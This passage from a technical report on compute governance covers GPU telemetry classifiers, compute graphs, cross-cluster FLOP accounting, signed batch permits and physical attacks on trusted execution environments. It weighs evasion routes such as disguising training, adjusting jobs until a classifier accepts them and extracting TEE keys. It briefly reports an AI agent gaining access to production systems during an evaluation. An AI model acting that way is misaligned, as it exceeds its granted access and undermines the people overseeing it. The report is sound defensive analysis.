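The broadest test so far seems to be in Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They made 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, and once a second recorded nine of the chip's own readings, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Of these runs, 867 were training, and the researchers disguised 421 of those as something else.

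The paper's classifier labelled 98.2 per cent of 30-second windows correctly. It recognised 98.9 per cent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the other work as training. These results must include some disguised training, because they cover 1,396 runs and only 983 were undisguised, although the paper introduces them as results for undisguised work.

A false-positive rate of 3 per cent would be hard to live with in a large data centre. If 10,000 accelerators did nothing but permitted work, and the same rate applied, a day would produce:

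10,000 × 2,880 windows × 0.0306 ≈ 880,000 false flags

Even if one window in 100 were training, only about a quarter of the flags would be correct. Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4 per cent of their flags were correct, but more than half of their runs were training. A regulator could raise the threshold or wait for several flags in a row, but would then miss more short or well-disguised jobs. Frequent false alarms also help a cheating owner, because inspectors get used to dismissing them.

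Rahman and Tajdari measured how well the classifier handled unfamiliar disguises by training it on all but one of 20 families of disguise and testing it on the one left out. Average accuracy was 95.2 per cent for disguises designed without using the classifier's internal details, and between 43 and 87 per cent for those designed with them. Training that ran on several accelerators at once was easier to detect, and the classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of it. This is encouraging, since the largest models need many accelerators, but the tests used no more than eight. All these results depend on the owner being unable to falsify the chip's readings, and owners can falsify them on present hardware.

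Classifiers that use an external current probe avoid that assumption. Gargiulo and Kulp's 97 per cent accuracy, described in the previous section, corresponds to a score of 0.955 when training, inference and non-AI work count equally. Kimpson's monitor, which was trained only on permitted work, wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of five-second windows while a model was generating text and 0.1 per cent while the chip was idle. It raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows were flagged, and this produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is too little data for a reliable rate, but at that rate a cluster of 10,000 accelerators would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day.

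Kimpson also found that gaps in the recordings can cause either false alarms or missed training. When the monitor had only recordings of text generation, it sounded the alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle, which inspectors would quickly notice. When Kimpson added idle recordings but used them only to set the alarm threshold, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarm on permitted work. Inspectors could expose this fault by running some ordinary training as a test, but they would have to include disguised training as well to reveal the contaminated threshold described in the previous section. That monitor still recognised over 99 per cent of ordinary training windows while missing a disguised form completely.

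Chip use may also be measurable when neither the server nor the accelerator is trustworthy. Saleh K. (2026) found in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that delays in computation and memory access can reveal patterns of use. These signals could support a classifier, though it is easier to show that a chip is busy than to identify its workload.

A developer whose job triggers a false alarm may not want to reveal the job to prove it is allowed. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could instead write a small, harmless program that triggers the same mistake. They also suggest keeping the classifier secret, updating it regularly and running each new version on old logs. Someone cheating covertly would then risk being detected by any future version. But an owner who does not mind being caught could keep adjusting a forbidden job until the current version accepted it.

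### Declared compute graphs

Scanning produces only a guess, so an exact answer requires the developer to describe the workload and the guarantee processor to check that description. The description is a compute graph, which records the workload's operations and the data passed between them. An entry might record that the accelerator multiplied one block of numbers by another and stored the result at a certain location, or that it sent a block to another accelerator.

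Such a graph directly shows several properties that matter to a regulator. The sizes of the weight blocks give the size of the model. The dimensions of the blocks give the amount of computation, because multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes about 2 × m × k × n FLOP. If all three dimensions are 4,096, that is about 137 billion FLOP. Training appears as a loop in which results calculated from the weights are used to update those same weights.

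A static graph describes the whole job in advance, so the guarantee processor can check it before anything runs and then confirm that the accelerator follows it. This requires a job whose steps do not depend on the data, such as a fixed number of inference steps with an ordinary dense model. A mixture-of-experts model does not meet this requirement, because it sends each token through only some of its parts, and which parts it uses depends on the token. DeepSeek V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. If the number of parts per token is fixed, the developer could still declare the total amount of computation in advance, but not the route the data will take.

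Rice's theorem (1953) also limits what anyone can learn from a program without running it. It shows that no procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. One such property is whether the program will ever update a model's weights. A checker can still judge many programs correctly if it rejects those it cannot analyse, or accepts only programs in which the length of every loop is fixed beforehand, but it will then also reject some harmless programs. Petrie and Aarne consider it unclear how much the theorem matters in practice, because accelerators mostly repeat a limited set of simple operations on large blocks of numbers.

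A dynamic graph avoids both problems because the developer's software declares each operation in a log as the accelerator performs it. The log records which branch the program took, so nobody has to predict it. The guarantee processor checks the log at intervals, for example whenever the developer saves the weights, and stops the job if the job breaks a rule. Some forbidden computation may therefore run before the processor detects it.

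The main difficulty with dynamic graphs is their size. Petrie and Aarne's figure of 10 kilobytes per second for one accelerator is based on about ten kernels per second, with a kilobyte to describe each. For 100,000 accelerators, the log would grow by 1 gigabyte per second. For a million, it would grow by 10 gigabytes per second, which is more than a solid-state drive can write.

The assumed kernel rate is far too low for some workloads. In the inference test by Asad and Grunseid described earlier, the software launched about 185 kernels on a B200 in a step of 4.51 milliseconds:

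185 ÷ 0.00451 ≈ 41,000 kernels per second

At a kilobyte per entry, the log would grow by 41 megabytes per second for a single accelerator. Since the same step repeats thousands of times, the log could record it in full once and then record only repetitions and changes. Even so, guarantee processors would have to divide the analysis, each reducing its part of the graph to a short summary.

Petrie and Aarne think dynamic graphs with automatic checks would be the most significant advance in this area. No one appears to have built such a system for a large cluster. Engineers would need a common language for describing workloads, tools that translate existing kernels into it, and programs that detect gradient descent or reinforcement learning in the translated descriptions.

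### A restricted framework

Checking a workload is difficult because the developer can run any program. With a restricted framework, the hardware accepts work only through a limited set of approved functions. A developer who wants to train a model enters the number of layers, their dimensions and the number of steps, and the framework compares these values with the rules before it starts the job. The framework can also leave out forbidden functions. A framework for inference, for example, would have no function that changes weights.

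The approved functions must be chosen carefully, because a programmer can assemble a backward pass from ordinary matrix multiplications even if there is no "train" command. The framework must also prevent programs from writing to the memory that holds the weights and from repeatedly loading slightly different weights.

This approach produces few false alarms and reveals little to outsiders, but it blocks legitimate work that its designers did not foresee. Researchers who invent a new type of model would have to wait until someone added the functions it needs. Adapting PyTorch, which many developers already use to define models, would make the switch easier. But PyTorch was not designed to be secure against its own users, and one overlooked flaw could let a program escape the restrictions.

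### Recomputing a random sample

A declared graph is useful only if the accelerator performs the declared operations. The guarantee processor can test this with the random recalculation described earlier. To check one number in the result of a matrix multiplication, it needs only one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. In the example with dimensions of 4,096, that takes about 8,000 FLOP, compared with 137 billion for the full multiplication. The processor should choose which numbers to check only after the accelerator has returned its result, since otherwise the owner could calculate just those numbers correctly.

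If the accelerator did a different job from the one declared, almost every number would be wrong and a few checks would reveal it, but they would probably miss a single altered number among millions. Recomputation confirms only that the declared work took place. An accelerator that finished early could do something else in the remaining time, so the guarantee processor also has to account for the chip's whole capacity.

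An inspector can apply the same idea to complete inference requests by rerunning a sample elsewhere. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) estimates the cost for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. The inspector reruns 50 batches of 64 sequences, with 6,000 tokens in each sequence, at two FLOP per parameter and token:

2 × 10¹¹ × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

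Three modern server CPUs could do this in a day, or about 30 if imitating the accelerator's arithmetic in software makes the work ten times slower. The 3,200 sequences give the same 96 per cent chance of detecting 0.1 per cent misreporting as the 3,200 challenges to the gateway in the previous section:

1 − (1 − 0.001)³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

This assumes that false records are scattered at random. If the owner falsifies whole batches, the inspector has effectively taken only 50 samples, and the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Choosing one sequence from each of 3,200 different batches should avoid the problem with a similar amount of computation.

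### Whether the arithmetic repeats exactly

The same calculation can give slightly different bits each time it runs, which makes results harder to compare. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Accelerators split long sums into parts that they add in parallel, and they may split them differently from one run to the next.

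If a checker tolerates small differences, a cheating owner could hide messages in them, or use altered software that leaves time for other work, and blame rounding for any mismatch. The owner could not use that excuse if the checker required exact agreement.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that inference is repeatable if the inspector knows enough about how it ran. Cankaya repeated runs with two widely used programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, without changing them or switching on special settings. The results were bit-for-bit identical whenever the accelerator model, software versions, weights, number format, batch size and division of work between chips stayed the same. The only true randomness came from "atomic" additions, in which parallel parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. In these tests, only certain kernels for models with weights compressed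 to integers used atomic additions.

Cankaya also built a CPU program that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia accelerators. It exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers for the attention part of Qwen3-4B, a small model. An inspector might therefore not need the same hardware as the owner, though someone would have to extend the program to mixture-of-experts models and update it as Nvidia's software changes.

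Results are much less stable when conditions vary, as they do on a busy server. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing the batch size, splitting prompts into pieces of different lengths, and reusing or recalculating stored intermediate results. They ran vLLM and SGLang in the modes meant to make results independent of such changes. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched in every comparison. The fourth matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between generating text token by token and processing the same text in one go. With Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations had some mismatches in every kind of comparison.

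These findings are consistent with Cankaya's, because Cankaya kept conditions fixed and Qin and colleagues deliberately changed them. The findings show that an inspector needs a detailed record of how the server handled each request, and cannot rely on a setting labelled "deterministic". Qin and colleagues wrote their own inference program and proved, under stated assumptions, that scheduling cannot affect its results. The program passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models and generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's equivalent mode, but more slowly than the ordinary modes of both programs.

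Estimates of the overhead of this stability vary widely. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an early method from the company Thinking Machines Lab lowered throughput by about 61.5 per cent, and by about 34 per cent after SGLang's developers improved it. Cankaya gives about 20 per cent for the same company's method, and notes that DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for its V4 model.

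Another problem is that a guarantee processor's circuits differ from the accelerator's. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) found that the A100, L40S and H100 produce different results from the same model and prompt. It also describes a replacement for one common type of layer that always adds numbers in the same order and gives bit-for-bit identical results on three generations of Nvidia chips. The guarantee processor would have to either use standardised operations like this one or imitate its accelerator's rounding exactly.

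Software that gives the same result for any batch size also removes a clue that an inspector could use. With ordinary software, an owner who secretly adds sequences to a batch may change the rounding in the results for the declared ones. Even with ordinary software, this clue is unreliable. Cankaya found that batch size made no difference when the model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens.

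Cankaya did not test training, where atomic additions are more common, for instance in some versions of the backward pass. Replacements for these additions exist, and DeepSeek uses repeatable kernels in training. SGLang developers have made a form of reinforcement learning fully reproducible, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*. Exact checks of training therefore look achievable, but none of these studies rechecked a training run on thousands of accelerators.

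### Counting FLOP across a cluster

Enforcing a limit on total computation requires much less information than a full compute graph provides. A developer might claim that 80 per cent of a data centre is doing inference when all of it is training one model, or might present one long run as several unrelated ones. Petrie and Aarne propose ignoring the stated purpose and counting all the computation that could have influenced a result.

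Each accelerator starts with a power cycle, which erases its memory. Its interlock creates a new session number and sets that session's FLOP count to zero. The count then rises as the accelerator works, using performance counters, the kernels it runs or an estimate from its power consumption. The interlock also keeps a log with a separate entry for every other accelerator whose work may have affected its data. Whenever data leaves, the interlock sends the whole log with it. The receiving interlock updates its own log by this rule:

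new entry for a source = the larger of its own entry and the received entry

Counts only rise, so the larger number is the more recent. The total for any piece of data is the sum of all the entries.

The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back.

| Event | With a single running total | With a log by source |
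|---|---|---|
| A computes | A has 2,000 | A has A: 2,000 |
| B receives A's data and computes | B has 3,000 | B has A: 2,000 and B: 1,000 |
| A receives B's data | A has 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A has A: 2,000 and B: 1,000, total 3,000 |

With a single total, A counts its own 2,000 FLOP twice. Accelerators in a training run exchange results at every step, so such errors would multiply until the total was meaningless.

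Each log entry needs 16 bytes for the session number and 12 for the count, so a million sources take up 28 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne round to 30. The log stays the same size however long the job runs, whereas the full compute graph for 100,000 accelerators would, by their low estimate, grow by 1 GB/s and reach 3.6 terabytes after an hour.

Sending the log is a greater burden than storing it. A 30-megabyte log takes 0.3 milliseconds to send over a 100 GB/s link, so sending about 3,300 logs per second would leave no room for other data. Petrie and Aarne regard 30 megabytes as insignificant beside the gigabytes that accelerators usually exchange, but very large clusters would have to send only summaries for groups of accelerators, an option they also mention.

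If the interlock sends its log before the data, the accelerator could do more work that affects the data not yet sent. The interlock therefore adds an allowance for this work to its own count in advance, and stops the transfer if the accelerator exceeds the allowance. This overstatement does not accumulate, because receivers keep the largest entry instead of adding entries together.

The method usually overcounts. An accelerator that works on two unrelated jobs without a power cycle in between passes on the computation from both. The method can also undercount, since an accelerator might try many solutions and send only the best one, with an entry that predates some of the failed attempts.

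When a finished model leaves the cluster, the interlock can attach a signed certificate containing the log. Anyone who later combines several results can compare the session numbers to avoid counting shared work twice. Outsiders need to see only a shorter certificate stating that the total was below the limit, as Petrie and colleagues propose.

### Computation hidden in outside data

An owner could get around the count by exporting a half-trained model, discarding its certificate, and bringing the weights back as ordinary "training data". The interlock would then have no record of the computation used to train them. To prevent this, it logs the hash and size of everything that arrives from outside, and the rules require either an explanation or a delay.

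For an explanation, an auditor examines the data, perhaps by checking the sources of a random sample, and signs a statement that people produced it. The hash in the statement must match the one in the log. For a delay, the auditor confirms having seen the hash a certain time ago and doesn't need to look at the data. An entry in a public blockchain could serve the same purpose.

The necessary delay depends on what the owner is trying to do. Accelerators that train a model together exchange results constantly, so a few seconds may be enough to make it impractical to join two clusters secretly. Stopping an owner from continuing an earlier run takes months. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a system that halts every job at 10²⁶ FLOP and delays outside data by three months. They write that reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would require ten restarts and at least 30 months. In fact it takes ten runs, the first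 of which has nothing to wait for:

(10 − 1) × 3 months = 27 months

The runs themselves add further time. If each took two months, the model would be finished after 47 months. The wait delays only that model, so the owner can use the cluster to work on others in the meantime.

Small amounts of data could enter without explanation or delay, as long as the log records them. Llama 3's 405 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, take up 810 gigabytes, so smuggling in such a model under an allowance of one gigabyte a day would take 810 days. Text written by a model is harder to control, because a small, well-chosen collection of it can pass on part of what an expensive model has learned. If the text comes from a cluster with interlocks, a certificate can show how much computation went into it. For text from anywhere else, counting that computation depends on an auditor telling machine writing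 from human writing, and it is doubtful that anyone can do this reliably.

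## Authorising a cluster to run a batch of inputs

A trained model performs much the same operations whether it is drafting an honest contract or a fraudulent one, so counting FLOP or checking a compute graph cannot show what people are using the model for. An authoriser who wants to control how the model is used has to approve the inputs as well as the program and the machines.

A batch permit would be a signed approval of one classified batch on one named cluster. "Classified" means that a program has sorted the inputs into a category that decides whether they may run, not that they are secret. Petrie and colleagues propose signed training runs, and the procedure below extends their proposal to cover inputs. It combines published parts: Petrie and Aarne's protocol for forming encrypted clusters, their method of hashing outside data, the attestation from confidential computing, and the single-use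 approvals that El-Hadedy tested.

### Forming an encrypted cluster

A permit for a named cluster means little if the owner can quietly connect other accelerators to it. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, the guarantee processors encrypt the traffic between members with keys that outsiders do not have. The protocol has seven steps:

1. The owner declares which devices will take part, by their unique IDs, and which of them may send data to which.
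2. Each guarantee processor works out from this declaration where it has to send data.
3. It looks up the public keys of those recipients, either (a) by asking an outside authority for approval or (b) in a table stored on the device.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
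6. Each recipient decrypts the session keys it receives and can check that the senders have approval to communicate with it.
7. It loads the approved keys into the circuit that decrypts incoming data.

If approval comes from an outside authority, that authority receives the list of recipients and returns their public keys with a signed certificate that may limit bandwidth or time. The authority learns the layout of the cluster before any work starts and can refuse to approve it. A central service could also reduce slow public-key cryptography in very large clusters where every device sends data to every other.

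With a local table, a cluster can form without contacting anyone. Each device uses the table to check that the others are genuine, but nobody has approved the combination. The manufacturer would normally supply the table, much as Nvidia already supports attestation checks in data centres with no internet connection. Under a treaty, each party that monitors production could publish its own table, and third parties could compare them. A batch permit can work with either variant, because the permit can list the approved members.

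Each device uses one session key for everything it sends, since accelerators often send the same data to many others. This saves work, but an attacker who breaks into one device obtains the session key of every device that sends data to it. The attacker can then read everything those devices send, including data meant for others, and send false data in their name.

The number of keys the attacker obtains depends on which devices send data to each other. In a ring, where each device receives data from one neighbour, the attacker obtains one other device's key. If 10,000 devices all send to one another, the attacker obtains every key. Using a separate key for each pair of sender and recipient would limit this exposure, but the cluster would need almost 100 million keys instead of 10,000, and a sender would have to encrypt the same data thousands of times.

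False data could also hide computation. An owner who controlled one compromised member could pass off results from accelerators outside the cluster as another member's work, with a FLOP log that omitted most of the computation behind them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device occasionally sign a hash of its recent traffic with its private key, which the other members do not have. Recipients could then detect false data, though only afterwards, and the system would have to allow for lost packets. The signatures would not stop an attacker from reading the traffic.

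### From inputs to a permit

The owner first declares the cluster and the program. The program's hash must cover everything that affects how the model responds, including the weights, the serving software and any safeguards. Otherwise the owner could obtain a permit for a cautious model and run the inputs through a different one.

The owner then hashes each input and combines the results into a single hash for the batch. If the owner uses a hash tree, a standard way of combining hashes, a guarantee processor can check one input against the batch hash without having the other inputs. The owner should add a random number to each input before hashing it, because otherwise somebody who saw the hash of a short question could work out the question by hashing likely guesses.

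Next, a classifier running in a TEE reads the inputs and assigns the batch to a category. The TEE signs a statement containing the batch hash, the category and the hash of the classifier. The authoriser doesn't need to see the inputs to check that the right classifier ran.

Petrie and Aarne suggest a similar approach for workloads, in which a language model would review kernel logs on the owner's premises. The model could run on the monitored accelerators or on separate secure hardware. The 2024 interim report by Petrie and colleagues notes that the monitored accelerators may return false results for the calculation that is supposed to check them. The proposed remedy is the random recalculation described earlier.

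The classifier's TEE is a critical weak point in any case. An owner who broke into it could make the classifier declare every batch harmless, and the authoriser would then sign genuine permits for all of them. Because current confidential computing is not claimed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, the classifier would need its own secure enclosure or would have to run on the authoriser's premises. Running it on the authoriser's premises would require the owner to send confidential inputs there.

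If the category is acceptable, the authoriser signs a permit with seven fields.

| Field | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Batch hash | Replacing the approved inputs with others |
| Category and classifier version | Relying on an outdated classifier, or running a restricted category on a machine not cleared for it |
| Program hash | Using a different model or removing its safeguards |
| Cluster members | Running the batch on other accelerators |
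| Operation limit | Doing extra work under cover of the batch |
| Expiry time | Stockpiling permits |
| Nonce | Using the permit twice |

Every guarantee processor in the cluster checks the signature, the time and the nonce, confirms that its own device is on the list, and compares the program hash with the software about to run. The nonce could be a hash of random numbers from all the members, which would make the permit valid only for that group in that session. No member should release any data until all have accepted the permit. Otherwise, part of the cluster might start work on a batch that another part rejects.

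The members then mark the permit as used and start the job. As the inputs arrive, the interlocks compare them with the batch hash and block any that do not match. This requires interlocks on the frontend network as well as the backend. The guarantee processors also count operations and stop the job if it reaches its limit.

The cluster has to mark the permit as used before it starts the batch. If it did so only at the end, an owner could cut the power just before the job finished, keep the results and run the batch again. The record must also survive a power cut, unless the cluster generates a new nonce each time it starts up.

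### A worked example

Suppose a data centre has 139 racks of 72 accelerators, or 10,008 in total. Each rack is a separate cluster and runs its own copy of a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. A batch contains 1,000 inputs. On average, the model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500 for each input, and a rack finishes the batch in 40 seconds. These figures are illustrative assumptions, as are the others in this example. At two FLOP per parameter and token, one batch requires:

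2 × 10¹¹ × 1,000 × 2,500 = 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The authoriser sets the limit at 6 × 10¹⁷ to allow for longer answers. Even if the owner found a way to use the whole margin for hidden training, in every batch on every rack, the training would take about nine years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

The data centre needs 139 ÷ 40, or about 3.5, permits per second. For a million accelerators used the same way, the authoriser would sign about 350 permits per second, far fewer than the embedded locks described earlier would need for licences of a week or less. Approving each input separately would take 1,000 times as many signatures.

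| Step | Assumption | Added delay |
|---|---|---:|
| Collecting the batch | 25 inputs arrive per second | up to 40 s |
| Hashing | 8 megabytes at 1 GB/s | 0.008 s |
| Classification | Classifier with 1 billion parameters, on one accelerator that sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 4 s |
| Request and signature | Network connection and short queue | 0.2 s |
| Checking the permit | All 72 guarantee processors at once | 0.01 s |

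Once the batch is complete, approval takes about 4.2 seconds. The rack can process one batch while the next is awaiting approval, so it does not have to stand idle. Fourteen accelerators would be enough to classify the inputs for the entire data centre.

Users would notice the delay more than the owner would. The first person to submit an input to a batch would wait 40 seconds for it to fill, plus the time for approval. That is acceptable for summarising an archive overnight but not for a conversation. Smaller batches would shorten the wait, but the authoriser would have to sign more often. With 25 inputs in each batch, the first user would wait about 1.3 seconds for collection and approval together, and the data centre would need 139 permits per second.

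Larger batches are also more likely to fail. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless input in 1,000, the chance that a batch of 1,000 harmless inputs passes is:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent

Nearly two-thirds of harmless batches would fail, so the classifier should output a list of the inputs it flagged for the owner. The owner can then remove those inputs, compute a new batch hash and request a permit for the rest. This adds a fraction of a second if the classifier has already signed a category for each input. The flagged inputs could go to a human reviewer or to a model with stricter safeguards.

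If the connection to the authoriser fails, the racks can keep using the permits they already have. A stock of 15 permits would last ten minutes, and permits should stay valid for at least that long. Once the permits run out, the cluster stops, even though its owner has done nothing wrong. The 2024 interim report suggests delivering licences through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction, so that confidential information cannot leave by the same route. A diode would not be enough for batch permits, because the cluster must first send the batch hash to the authoriser.

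A failure inside the cluster causes a different problem, because the members have already marked the permit as used. Suppose a rack loses an accelerator after answering 400 of its 1,000 inputs. The guarantee processors could sign a record of the completed inputs, and the authoriser could then issue a new permit for the other 600. Without that record, the authoriser would have to either approve the whole batch again or make the owner bear the loss. Hardware fails so often in large clusters that this process would have to be automatic.

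### The nearest working systems

El-Hadedy's FPGA gate, described earlier in the discussion of operating licences, is a working example of single-use approval. A job on this small device is a matrix multiplication. The processor normally starts it with 12 writes to the accelerator's registers, which specify where the inputs, weights and results are in memory and how large the matrices are. The gate releases either all 12 writes together or none, and it releases them only if the job's sequence number is higher than any it has accepted before.

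A software simulation shows the benefit of checking the whole job first. El-Hadedy created 11,000 mixtures, each combining the first part of one approved job with the rest of another. When the simulated gate checked each write separately, 8,000 of these mixtures started the accelerator in a configuration that nobody had approved. Checking the whole job stopped all of them. A cluster would have the same weakness if each guarantee processor acted on its own part of a permit before the others had checked theirs.

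The hardware tests used SmolLM2, a language model with 30 layers that needs 210 approved jobs for each run. After each rejected job, the gate accepted a fresh approved one without a restart. Without this ability, an attacker could disable the machine by sending it bad jobs. The gate's delay was between 0.5 and 1.4 per cent of the job's running time. El-Hadedy did not measure how long the authority took to encrypt and deliver a job, and in the worked example those tasks take far longer than the final check.

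The most important difference from a batch permit is that the gate does not check the inputs. An approved job fixes the memory address the accelerator reads from, but the software can still put different data there. In the worked example, this would be like approving a batch without its hash.

*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) authorises single inferences on an even smaller device, a microcontroller of the kind found in sensors. The company that supplies a model gives the customer a token that sets out how the customer may use the model. The customer then issues a token for each inference. The device checks this token, runs the model and returns the result with a proof that the intended program and model produced it. The recipient can check the proof without seeing the original sensor data.

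The supplier uses the tokens to limit the number of inferences, because someone who sends the model enough carefully chosen inputs may be able to steal it by reconstructing it from its answers. On the researchers' test board, this protection added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07 per cent, to each inference. An authoriser could likewise limit the number of batches an owner submits, since an owner with unlimited attempts can keep rewording a forbidden request until the classifier accepts it.

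| | FPGA gate | Microcontroller | Batch permit on a GPU cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of approval | One matrix multiplication | One inference | Perhaps 1,000 inputs |
| Checks the content of inputs | No | No | Yes, through the classifier and batch hash |
| Devices that must agree | 1 | 1 | 72 in the example, thousands in a large cluster |
| Defence against invasive physical attacks | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Needed against a hostile owner |

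Both systems are very different from a GPU cluster, and copying the FPGA gate onto a modern accelerator would not work well. Software can launch about 41,000 kernels per second on a B200, as calculated earlier, so an extra ten microseconds per kernel would add 0.41 seconds to every second of work. A permit that covers a whole batch avoids this delay, but the guarantee processors then have to confirm that thousands of kernels belong to the approved program. The two working systems show that single-use approval can add little overhead on one device, but they provide no evidence about coordinating approval across many accelerators or judging what an input is for.

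### Clusters and workloads that always run

An authoriser who could stop every cluster by withholding permits would have enormous power over the clusters' owners. To limit that power, Petrie and colleagues propose a baseline ruleset, a simple set of permissions that a chip falls back on when its licence or its full rules expire. This ruleset, which they compare to a bill of rights, could always allow small clusters and certain workloads known to be safe.

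The interim report explains how guarantee processors could enforce a maximum cluster size. By default, each chip communicates with others only at very low bandwidth. To form a small cluster, the chips confirm that they have the same list of members and that their combined computing speed is below a threshold. They can then exchange data freely within the cluster, while traffic to the outside stays slow. The limit on outside traffic could apply to the average over several days, so that the owner can load data quickly at the start of a job and remove the results at the end. Fast backups could also be allowed if only the same cluster can decrypt them.

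The slow outside connection prevents an owner from combining many small clusters into a large one. With a limit averaging 1 megabyte per second, Llama 3's 810 gigabytes of weights would take more than nine days to transfer. Clusters training such a model together would make almost no progress if they exchanged a full set of corrections to the weights at every step. Training methods that exchange data less often would weaken this barrier.

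Petrie and colleagues suggest two ways to choose the threshold. One is to set it so low that even many exempt clusters together could not carry out a training run large enough for the rules to treat as dangerous. A single rack of 72 accelerators, each sustaining 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would take about 44 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. This threshold needs a safety margin, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. The other is to match the threshold to what people can already build from chips without guarantee processors, since a stricter limit would achieve little.

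An exemption for small clusters that was designed for training could make batch permits ineffective. The 139 racks in the worked example answer inputs independently, with little communication between them. If the rules exempted clusters of up to 72 accelerators, the whole data centre could answer about 300 million inputs a day without a permit. To prevent this, the exempt size would have to be too small to run the models that concern the authoriser, or the developer would have to encrypt those models so that only clusters requiring permits could decrypt them.

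The second kind of standing permission covers particular workloads, whatever the size of the cluster. An authority could sign the hash of a common scientific simulation, or of a specific model with specific safeguards, and any chip would then run it without a licence. Petrie and colleagues note that most chips used for inference might never need a licence if authorities approved the popular models. Owners would apply for one only to develop models or run programs that nobody had approved in advance.

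Such permissions protect owners only if the authority cannot take them back, which also means nobody can reliably correct a mistake in them. Owners can decline to install a new baseline, because otherwise the authority could replace a generous baseline with a useless one. A loophole in the cluster-size rule would therefore remain open on every chip whose owner kept the original version. An approved model poses a similar danger, because people may discover harmful uses long after its release.

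Authorities could reduce the risk by approving little at first, or by giving each permission a fixed term of several years. Mistaken permissions would then eventually expire, but owners would depend on the authority again at renewal. It also matters who may grant permissions, because if each state could sign its own workloads, any state could exempt its own projects from an international agreement.

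### Errors, divided tasks and intent

The classifier in the worked example would have to handle about 300 million inputs a day. If it wrongly flagged one harmless input in 1,000, it would raise about 300,000 false alarms a day. Reviewing each one for three minutes would take about 1,900 people working eight hours a day. Suppose one input in 100,000 was forbidden and the classifier caught 99 per cent of those. It would find about 2,970 forbidden inputs and miss 30, and only about 1 per cent of all its flags would be correct. An authoriser might accept these results for a narrow category of extremely dangerous requests, but they would be hard to justify for a broad category, where the burden on lawful users would be much greater than the benefit.

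A person can also divide a forbidden task into harmless parts. Someone planning a fraud might ask for a company logo in one batch, an invoice template in another and a payment reminder in a third. Each request is ordinary, so a classifier that checks each batch separately is unlikely to reject any of them. Checking each batch against the user's earlier requests would require a lasting record of what people ask, and the user could still spread the requests over several accounts or companies.

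Petrie and colleagues describe the same weakness at the level of whole models. A developer could build a large system from several smaller networks, each within the permitted size, and send each input to the most suitable one. The chip running one network cannot easily detect that the network is part of a larger system. They suggest requiring an authenticated connection between a human user and the model, so that the developer cannot secretly feed one network's output to another as if a person had written it. Regulators could also look for many similar training runs at the same time. Splitting a system usually makes it less capable, so a lower size limit could offset some of the evasion.

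AI agents create a further difficulty because most of their inputs do not exist when the job starts. An agent reads a web page or runs a command, and the result becomes its next input. A permit for a fixed batch would stop the agent at its first step, while one that allowed new inputs would cover material no classifier had examined, so the classifier would have to check each step as it happened. El-Hadedy cites a July 2026 incident in which an AI agent gained access to production systems at the company Hugging Face during a model evaluation. The evaluation's opening instructions might well have passed a classifier, because they came from a developer testing its own model.

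Even a classifier that interpreted every input correctly could not always determine how someone intended to use the answer. Petrie and colleagues give the example of searching software for security flaws. A maintainer looking for a flaw to repair and an intruder looking for one to exploit may submit the same code with the same question and receive the same answer. They differ in what they do after the result has left the chip, where no guarantee processor can observe it.

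Blocking all such requests would deprive defenders of a valuable tool, while allowing all of them would help attackers. An authoriser could base its decision on who is asking. It might issue permits for such requests only to organisations that have passed an audit, or require proof that the applicant maintains the software. Maintainers can prove this fairly easily, but independent researchers often look for flaws in other people's software. A dishonest employee of an approved organisation could also use its permit.

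Petrie and colleagues suggest getting the missing context from outside the chip, through inspections, whistleblower rewards, and financial and other intelligence. The authoriser could then refuse further permits to someone who had misused earlier results. Hardware could enforce that refusal, but people would first have to investigate how the results had been used.

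## Protecting the hardware against physical tampering

A batch permit restricts a cluster's owner only while the guarantee processor that checks it stays in place and keeps its keys secret. The owner can take a server out of its rack, open it, and work on it for months with any tools they can buy. Vendors of commercial confidential computing generally do not promise that their products will withstand physical attacks like this.

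### What physical access does to attestation

In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments and use them to forge attestations. The most far-reaching of these attacks, TEE.fail, also affects accelerators. The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) reports that the researchers extracted some keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted, and that such keys could compromise Nvidia's confidential computing, so that AI workloads ran without its protection.

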